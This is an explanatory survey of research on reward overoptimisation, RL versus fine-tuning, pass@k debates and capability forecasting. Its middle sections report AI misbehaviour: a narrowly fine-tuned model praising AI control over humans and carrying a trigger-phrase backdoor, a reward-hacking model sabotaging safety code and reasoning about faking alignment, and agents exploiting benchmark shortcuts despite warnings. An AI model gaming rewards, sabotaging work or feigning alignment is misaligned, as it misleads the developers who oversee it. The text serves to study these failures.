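In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation never used.

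They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gold score R well:

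R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes the initial benefit of optimising and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) under best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β − 1) under reinforcement learning. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak comes at about 1,400 answers, and choosing from more than that lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from values of n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it at values up to 60,000.

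Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The usual KL penalty was disappointing. It stopped the model from drifting as far, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty, so stopping the training early would have done the same job. (Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.)

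The gold model was only a stand-in for human raters, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what they want. Later work has extended the result but has the same limitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

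*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proposes that performance grows roughly like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Under this formula, further optimisation brings no benefit once K exceeds log M. Doubling the useful amount of optimisation would require squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

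### Transfer and forgetting

In these experiments, both scores were for the same task. Other researchers have asked whether training on one task helps or harms performance on others. The effect depends partly on whether the developer uses reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate worked answers.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on two tasks, a card game with simple arithmetic and navigating streets from images. The researchers changed the rules or appearance of each task after training. Models trained by reinforcement learning handled the changes, while models trained by SFT tended to keep applying the old rules. Reinforcement learning still needed some SFT beforehand, because without it the model did not produce answers in a stable format. The paper's title is broader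 than its evidence, which comes from only two tasks. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that SFT on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, can match or beat reinforcement learning in some settings.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those with strong mathematics scores had not gained much elsewhere. Published models differ in many ways, so the team also trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The reinforcement learning version generalised well to other subjects, while the SFT version often lost general abilities. SFT also changed the model's internal representations and word choice much more than reinforcement learning did. This comparison suggests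 that the training method caused at least part of the difference between the published models.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) examined forgetting more broadly. They took seven finished Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of up to 80 billion parameters and trained them further on legal or medical material. They then used 28 existing benchmarks, some adapted, to compare each model with its original version on what it can do when well prompted, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats.

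After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. A developer who checked only those two benchmarks would have missed the decline.

SFT on instructions caused most of the damage. Under matched training conditions, it lowered scores by an average of 12.66%, compared with 2.71% for DPO. The largest changes were often in default behaviour. Gemma's willingness to attempt underspecified tasks fell by 54.9% after legal SFT, and Llama's answers became 35.8% less wordy. Shorter answers may suit some users, so not every change is a loss. It is harder to defend the 7.1% drop in Llama models' refusals of unsafe requests after DPO on legal data.

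Thede and colleagues tried several remedies. Replacing the legal data with general training data from Tülu 3 helped some abilities and harmed others. Averaging the new weights with the old ones and restricting how much training could change the weights both reduced forgetting, but they also reduced the gain in legal ability. Running DPO after SFT recovered some losses, such as Llama's instruction-following deficit, which shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. The team also tested GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, on medium-sized models. On average, it caused about as little forgetting as DPO, but it harmed instruction following and formatting more in some models. This broadly agrees with the earlier comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning.

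### Whether RLVR adds ability or reliability

Even on the trained task, researchers disagree about what RLVR changes. It may teach a model to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The usual way to tell these apart is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

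1 − (1 − p)^k.

Consider an invented test with two problems, where RLVR makes the model much better at one and much worse at the other:

| | Success in 1 attempt | Success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A before training | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Problem A after training | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Problem B before training | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Problem B after training | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| Average before training | 0.16 | 0.96 |
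| Average after training | 0.45 | 0.51 |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that trained models outperformed their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 32-billion-parameter models on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the base model solved about 9% more problems when given 128 attempts at each.

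Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to sample solutions its base model could already produce, but narrows the range of problems the model can solve. A model trained by distillation stayed ahead of its base model at every k (the number of samples per problem), so they think distillation can add something new.

A base model might reach correct answers by luck when it has hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, though they checked only a small number of mathematics solutions. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because an answer has to pass every test case.

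Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They had a small DeepSeek model judge each chain several times, then compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RLVR-trained version. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for up to 1,024 attempts on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended.

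They explain the result with a short theorem. RLVR rewards only the final answer, but if valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, it earns more reward on average and becomes more common. The theorem covers the training problems and does not guarantee transfer to others. The model did not improve on Minerva, which contains many physics problems, while the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers. The judge makes mistakes, although the team used several voting rules and checked some difficult cases by hand. Late in training, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning that the reward could not detect.

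Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported new patterns of reasoning. Wen and colleagues point out that the paper also reports some loss on pass@k.

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) retested the ProRL model and several others with better statistics. Pass@k values for neighbouring k reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang required clear evidence that the trained model was ahead at some k and behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested at ordinary limits on answer length, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for multiple comparisons.

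The length limit alone could change whether a crossover appeared. A base model often writes longer answers, and an answer that hits the limit counts as wrong. One trained model showed no crossover with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, an unconvincing one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. Yang then used the longest limit on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with that model's training set. ProRL raised success on the first attempt from about 60% to 72%, but fell 2.1 points behind the base model at 128 attempts. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss.

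Yang also found that RLVR can have opposite effects on equally hard problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL, the model solved one 105 times and the other 0 times. Across the models, most problems that the base model rarely solved became easier, but on 2–3% of the problems it could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. These problems accounted for the loss at large k. Longer training has therefore not disproved the crossover, but the crossover is not evidence that RLVR generally makes hard problems harder.

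In two smaller results from 2026, training moved pass@k at large k in opposite directions. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training on GSM8K. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They read the high starting pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That may be true of most problems, but it does not explain why the model could solve slightly more problems after training.

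Evidence from inside a model is also mixed. Bangera and Gupta trained simple detectors on the model's internal activity to recognise planted reasoning errors, and the detectors became no more accurate as RLVR progressed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no detectable link with reasoning early in training but a clear link by the end. But new features do not necessarily mean that the model can solve new problems.

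Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success under some set of conditions, so solving a problem once in 256 attempts is not enough. On that view, raising the success rate from 1% to 90% could give the model an ability it lacked, unless a better prompt would have done the same. Someone searching for dangerous abilities may care more about the 1% success rate, because an attacker who can check the results can keep trying until one attempt works.

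### Rewards that carry no information

If RLVR mostly strengthens existing behaviour, an inaccurate reward might sometimes work nearly as well as an accurate one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measuring accuracy on MATH-500, the same 500 problems that Wang and Heckel used. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, rewarding wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random by 21.4. The wrong-answer and random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

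Random rewards favour no answer on average, but the training algorithm limits how far each update can move the model. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours outputs the model was already likely to produce. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code that it does not run, and its answers are more accurate when it writes such code. After training with random rewards, the share of responses with such code rose from 65% to more than 90%.

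Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed contamination as the explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none. The team also generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily on these problems, but random and incorrect rewards did not.

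Exact reproduction of questions is strong evidence of contamination, but it does not rule out the other explanation. A model that has memorised questions may also have a favoured way of answering them, and training with random rewards could strengthen both its recall and that way of answering. Either way, the rise on MATH-500 is very weak evidence of what the model learned from the reward. A developer would need to repeat the training with random rewards, test on new problems and try a second family of models before attributing the gain to the reward.

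### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The studies of forgetting found that some abilities weakened, but targeted training can also produce new, unwanted behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. The examples contained nothing about the assistant's values or its attitude to people.

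The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example praising AI control over humans or giving malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 6% on a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, which is a better guide to how common the behaviour was. (Emergence in this case means an unexpected effect of training, not an ability that appears with scale.)

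A comparison model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore mattered, as well as the code itself. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The resulting model was misaligned only when the phrase was present, so an evaluator who did not know the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

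Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its normal behaviour. This takes little training, but the developer first has to notice the misalignment.

Betley and colleagues wrote the harmful examples deliberately. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues reported a similar effect in a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). They gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme that they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to earn rewards without solving the tasks, and its misbehaviour in unrelated tests increased at about the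 same time.

When the team asked the model to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. It also reasoned about pretending to be aligned in about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals. These rates do not apply to Anthropic's released models, because the team chose vulnerable tasks and told the model how to exploit them. The experiment still shows that reward hacking can have effects well beyond an inflated score.

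After standard safety training with conversational prompts, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three other measures worked better: preventing the reward hacking, using a wider variety of situations in safety training, and telling the model during reinforcement learning that exploiting the tasks was acceptable. This last method, "inoculation prompting", reduced misalignment by 75–90% even though the model cheated in more than 99% of cases. As with the computer security class, the instruction seems to have changed what the model learned from the same behaviour, but it did not make the programming scores more accurate.

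### Agents that find a shortcut

Developers increasingly ask AI agents to improve other models, so an agent may be the one optimising a measure. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when the measure has a known flaw. Each agent built a prediction model from a table of invented data and could repeatedly check its score on a public test. A shortcut in the data raised the public score but did not work on a hidden test.

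In one of the three tasks, the same entities, such as users or devices, appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up an entity's usual result. Another contained near-copies of the test cases. The third consisted of random noise, so no real improvement over guessing was possible.

The team ran seven agents from 2026, including ones based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and had two language models judge the submitted solutions. On average, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared entities, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the one with noise. By agent, it ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low rate is misleading because the agent recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the rest, its rate was 46.8%.

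In half of the runs, the instructions asked only for the best score. Looking up a known user's past results is not obviously cheating in that case, since many real systems serve the same users repeatedly. The other runs added a rule that warned against such shortcuts, but the rate of shortcut use fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment did not lower the rate, which was 56.3% with this step and 55.6% without it. Six of the seven agents usually showed some awareness of the shortcut in the runs where they used it.

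Accuracy typically fell 25 points from the public to the hidden tests in runs that the judges classified as hacking, and half a point in the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this gap does not independently confirm their verdicts. A third judge, from a model family outside the experiment, gave a similar overall hacking rate of 59.5%.

### What a measure fixed beforehand would have caught

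BaitBench's hidden test catches reward hacking because its designers knew the shortcut and removed it. A test drawn at random from the same table would have contained the same entities or near-copies, so the cheating solution would have scored well on it too. To catch reward hacking, a test that is fixed in advance and kept out of training must therefore also differ from the training data in a way that makes the shortcut fail.

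The forgetting in CapTrack would have been easier to catch. Most of the tests already existed, so a developer could have chosen them before the legal training and seen performance fall in other languages. This requires testing abilities that seem unrelated to the new task. A developer could also have planned to measure pass@k. Setting the number of attempts and the length limit in advance matters because Yang's results show that someone who chose them afterwards could find a crossover or avoid one.

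Over-optimisation is harder to detect outside a simulation because a developer has no gold model to measure quality with, and the proxy score keeps improving while quality falls. The closest substitute is to schedule fresh human judgements during training and keep them out of the reward, though these would still miss faults that the raters cannot see.

A test of code security fixed in advance would have found the insecure code in Betley and colleagues' model, but not the views it expressed on AI control. The open questions that exposed those views were easy to write beforehand, but it was hard to know that a change in programming style was a reason to ask them. Anthropic's experiment shows that even testing the right subject may not be enough, since the model passed conversational tests but misbehaved when given tasks to carry out. Developers can now include both kinds of test in their standard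 checks, but researchers found these particular effects by examining the models after training.

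## Forecasts of capabilities before training

A laboratory that keeps a measure out of training can still use it for planning, for instance to decide how large a model to train or which safeguards to prepare, but only if it can roughly predict the finished model's score. Without such a forecast, fixing the measure before training gives a cleaner result at the end but doesn't help the laboratory plan.

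Forecasts usually start from the pretraining loss, which developers can predict well. A model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −log p over a large amount of text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. As developers add compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law, so they can fit the curve to small models and use it to predict the loss of a much larger one. But developers can't tell from the loss alone whether the model will be able to debug software.

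### From loss to a benchmark score

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a two-step method to forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the same mixture of data. Training all the small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large ones.

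The first step predicts the "task loss", which is the loss on the text of a benchmark's correct answers, adjusted for their length:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other quantities come from fitting the formula to the small models, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

The second step converts the task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

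accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

Here b is the accuracy of guessing, a is the most a model can gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve and k is its steepness. Suppose b = 25%, a = 75%, k = 10 and L₀ = 0.8. As the task loss falls from 1.2 to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, accuracy rises from 26% to 34%, 62.5% and 91%. Each step lowers the loss by 0.2, but the first adds 8 points to accuracy and the other two add 29 each. If all of a developer's small models score about 26%, the developer can barely tell from those scores where the steep part of the curve begins.

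The forecasts were within 2 points of the true accuracy on four of eight tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. ARC-Challenge was the worst case, with a relative error of about 17%. When Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict accuracy from N and D in a single step, the average error was more than 30 points. But a single step can work under other conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a direct power law for log accuracy on twelve benchmarks, using 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. The simplest version requires a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters.

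A developer can partly tell in advance which forecasts to distrust. When a small model's loss on a task fluctuated more near the end of training, forecasts of the large model's accuracy on that task tended to have larger errors (a correlation of 0.82). Bhagia and colleagues left two noisy tests, BoolQ and Winogrande, out of their main results for this reason, so the 4-point average comes from a somewhat favourable selection of tests.

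They also scored every test by the cloze method. Models need several billion parameters before they can reliably answer by choosing a letter, so the small models would have given almost no information about performance in the multiple-choice format. A good forecast for one way of scoring MMLU may therefore be no use for another.

Meta used a similar two-step method to forecast how its flagship Llama 3 model would do on ARC Challenge, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A developer who uses such forecasts to choose between data mixtures makes the benchmark a target before testing the large model on it.

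### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecasts for a leading model. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of that compute.

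The pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) over a set of problems fell as a power of compute C:

average of −log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k).

For example, if the average is 2 for a small model and k = 0.2, then a thousand times more compute reduces the average to about 0.5, and the typical pass rate rises from 14% to 61%. Because of the logarithm, an improvement from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%, so progress is visible even while most attempts fail.

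OpenAI registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

Because OpenAI registered its forecasts in advance, the result is stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But the method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, so it forecasts how reliable a model will become at something smaller models can occasionally do. OpenAI also published a graph for only one of the six groups and withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

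The same report gives an example of a trend that did not continue, on Hindsight Neglect, a task about whether a bet was worth taking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model first sees examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose, then gets a question in which the outcome does not match the quality of the bet. For example, a player might win a bet that had a 5% chance of winning $10 and a 95% chance of losing $100. The bet was still a bad one, but a model that has learned to judge by the outcome will answer that it was worth taking.

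Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction. OpenAI cites this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. It does not list the task among its registered forecasts, so the reversal is not a failure of the method it used for HumanEval.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

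In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3, for example, could add and subtract three-digit numbers once it had 13 billion parameters, but four- and five-digit numbers required 175 billion.

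The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change to either. The experts had been wrong about what was missing and about when the ability would appear.

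Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the metric often creates the jump. For example, if a model writing a five-digit number gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole number right with probability p⁵.

| Accuracy per digit | Whole number right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
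| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

A researcher who scores only exact matches will see a model go from almost complete failure to frequent success, even though counting the wrong digits in the same answers would show steady improvement. Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time will get a whole five-digit answer right about once in 400 attempts, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 sums.

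Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, and the apparent jumps disappeared when the researchers counted wrong symbols instead of exact matches. When they kept exact matching but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They then examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact matching and multiple-choice accuracy. For the LaMDA family of models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score.

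This is convincing for arithmetic with long answers. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide gradual improvement, and had found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores stayed near chance. They added that the improving loss did not let them predict where the scores would jump. A forecaster still has to find a measure that improves smoothly, extrapolate it and convert the result into the score that matters. The change from 3% to 77% is real for someone who needs the whole number to be right, even if accuracy on individual digits rose gradually.

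The formula also assumes, without explaining why, that accuracy per digit improves smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. For example, a model that carries incorrectly may get several digits wrong together, and learning to carry would correct them all at once.

Some jumps remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark, for models at many stages of training. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues lowered this threshold on MMLU by giving models practice with multiple-choice questions, so part of it comes from the question format.

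Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.30 to 0.35 as a model grows, while that of one wrong answer rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The model now gets the question wrong, even though the right answer has become more probable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this movement of probability among wrong answers as the main source of the difficulty. However, when Bhagia and colleagues tried a version of task loss that took wrong answers into account, their forecasts for MMLU and HellaSwag became worse.

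Schaeffer and colleagues' emergence score, a statistic used to detect jumps, can also miss them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that disputes the metric explanation, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The emergence score divides the full range, 85 points, by the median step between neighbouring models, 10 points. This gives 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence according to the survey, even though the last step was 70 points.

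Whether a model acquires an ability may also depend partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that were trained on addition and then tested on longer numbers. Models that differed only in their random starting point fell into separate clusters of better and worse performance, even under a continuous measure of error. If large models behave the same way, an accurate forecast would have to give the probability that a training run produces the ability, and a single expensive run could not confirm or refute the forecast.

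### Predicting a jump by fine-tuning smaller models

OpenAI's method fails if no small model ever succeeds. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) addressed this case in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Like Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, they found that fine-tuning on a task lowers the threshold at which the ability appears. They measured how the threshold changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, then extrapolated to forecast it for a model that has only a few examples in its prompt.

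Their formula for performance is

performance = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, with E(D) = k(log D)^α + C.

L is the model's pretraining loss and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. Performance stays at B, roughly the level of guessing, until the loss falls below the threshold E(D), and A sets how fast performance rises after that. The team fitted the formula to the fine-tuned models, then set D to the number of examples in the prompt to predict the threshold without fine-tuning.

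They fitted it to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model that did little better than guessing when prompted, then checked the forecasts against 7- and 13-billion-parameter models from the same family. On all four tests, the predicted pretraining loss at the threshold was within 0.1 of the true value. They also repeated the fit without the stronger 3-billion-parameter versions to estimate how far ahead the method works. It gave useful forecasts with up to 4.3 times less compute than the ability required on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less on CoLA, a test of grammar, and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

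Snell and colleagues already had the larger models, so these forecasts were retrospective. They made one forecast of an unknown result, on the difficult programming benchmark APPS. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters solved 0.16% of its problems. They predicted that the ability to solve them would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept the same training data. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check this against.

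A factor of four is much smaller than the factor of a thousand in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, but Snell and colleagues were predicting success from models that had shown almost none. They do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold, and they expect the method to work less well for agents that must combine many skills.

### Borrowing data from other developers' models

Training a series of small models of increasing size is too expensive for most researchers to repeat for every test. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used existing models instead. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families and used principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to a few numbers. Three components explained about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first alone explained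 nearly 80%.

Within each family, the components rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much compute they needed to reach the same component values, but models with those values performed similarly on harder tests regardless of family. Ruan and colleagues could therefore fit one curve to models from many developers. They report that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve that they could predict from models weaker than Llama 2 7B. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

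Unlike OpenAI's forecast, the GPT-4 result relies on the finished model's scores on simpler tests, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's compute. Predicting one test score from others helps an evaluator who cannot run every test, but a developer who wants a forecast before training must first predict the simpler scores from compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training on the test task can also distort the relationship.

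### How often scores follow a smooth curve

Successful forecasts tend to cover tests that researchers chose because scores on them change predictably with scale, or averages over many tests. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that loss predicts average performance, and left individual tasks to future work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined its 46 tasks individually and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to fit, or had no visible trend.

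The trend also depended on seemingly minor choices. Losses on different training datasets are not comparable, so researchers measure every model's loss on the same text. When Lourie and colleagues changed that text from web pages to computer code, the training dataset that had looked better for CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, looked worse. Performance on CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one project's results but rose and fell in another's, where the questions had fewer answer options.

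The 39% counts only tasks that closely fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. Some of the jumps might fit the S-shaped curve that Bhagia and colleagues used. Other tasks may have looked irregular only because the models were too similar. BoolQ, for example, showed no trend in a project whose models covered a narrow range of losses, but showed one where the range was wider. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may overcome the problem. For now, developers have to check that a test scales predictably in their own set-up before relying on a forecast.

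Later methods do better on some of these tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the records of many open models and uses it to extrapolate scores without assuming a particular curve. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. It also uses earlier accuracy scores from the model being forecast, so it is better suited to predicting how a training run will continue than to deciding whether to start one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, reports evidence that pretraining loss tracks capability well if the pretraining data stays the same. That condition is hard to meet across generations of models because developers keep changing their data.

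### When training continues after pretraining

Most of these forecasts are for models that have only been pretrained, but users usually get models that have also been fine-tuned and trained with reinforcement learning. A forecast based only on pretraining compute could not have included the gain that DeepSeek's model made on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning.

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether measurements taken at the end of pretraining predict which of two models will be better after fine-tuning. They made 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, varying the training objective and data, and fine-tuned each on three kinds of task: common-sense reasoning, answering questions from retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. They compared all 1,225 pairs of models.

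The usual measurement is perplexity, the exponential of the loss, and lower is better. Choosing the model with the lower perplexity was wrong for more than 60% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Predictions were more accurate with a different loss, based on filling in missing passages, and with the models' scores when given a few examples. A classifier that combined five measurements was still wrong about 25% of the time. It was right for about 90% of the pairs with the largest differences in final performance, but close to chance for the most similar pairs. It was most useful for making a shortlist, because the best model was always among the seven or eight it ranked highest.

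Perplexity may have done poorly partly because some of the models were trained to predict the next token and others to fill in gaps, and ordinary perplexity favours the first kind. It might be more reliable for comparing models trained with the same objective. But the experiment shows that a measurement can track ability well as models grow and still mislead a developer choosing between models of the same size. Zeng and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on standard tasks, so their results do not show how well anyone can predict the results of long reinforcement learning.

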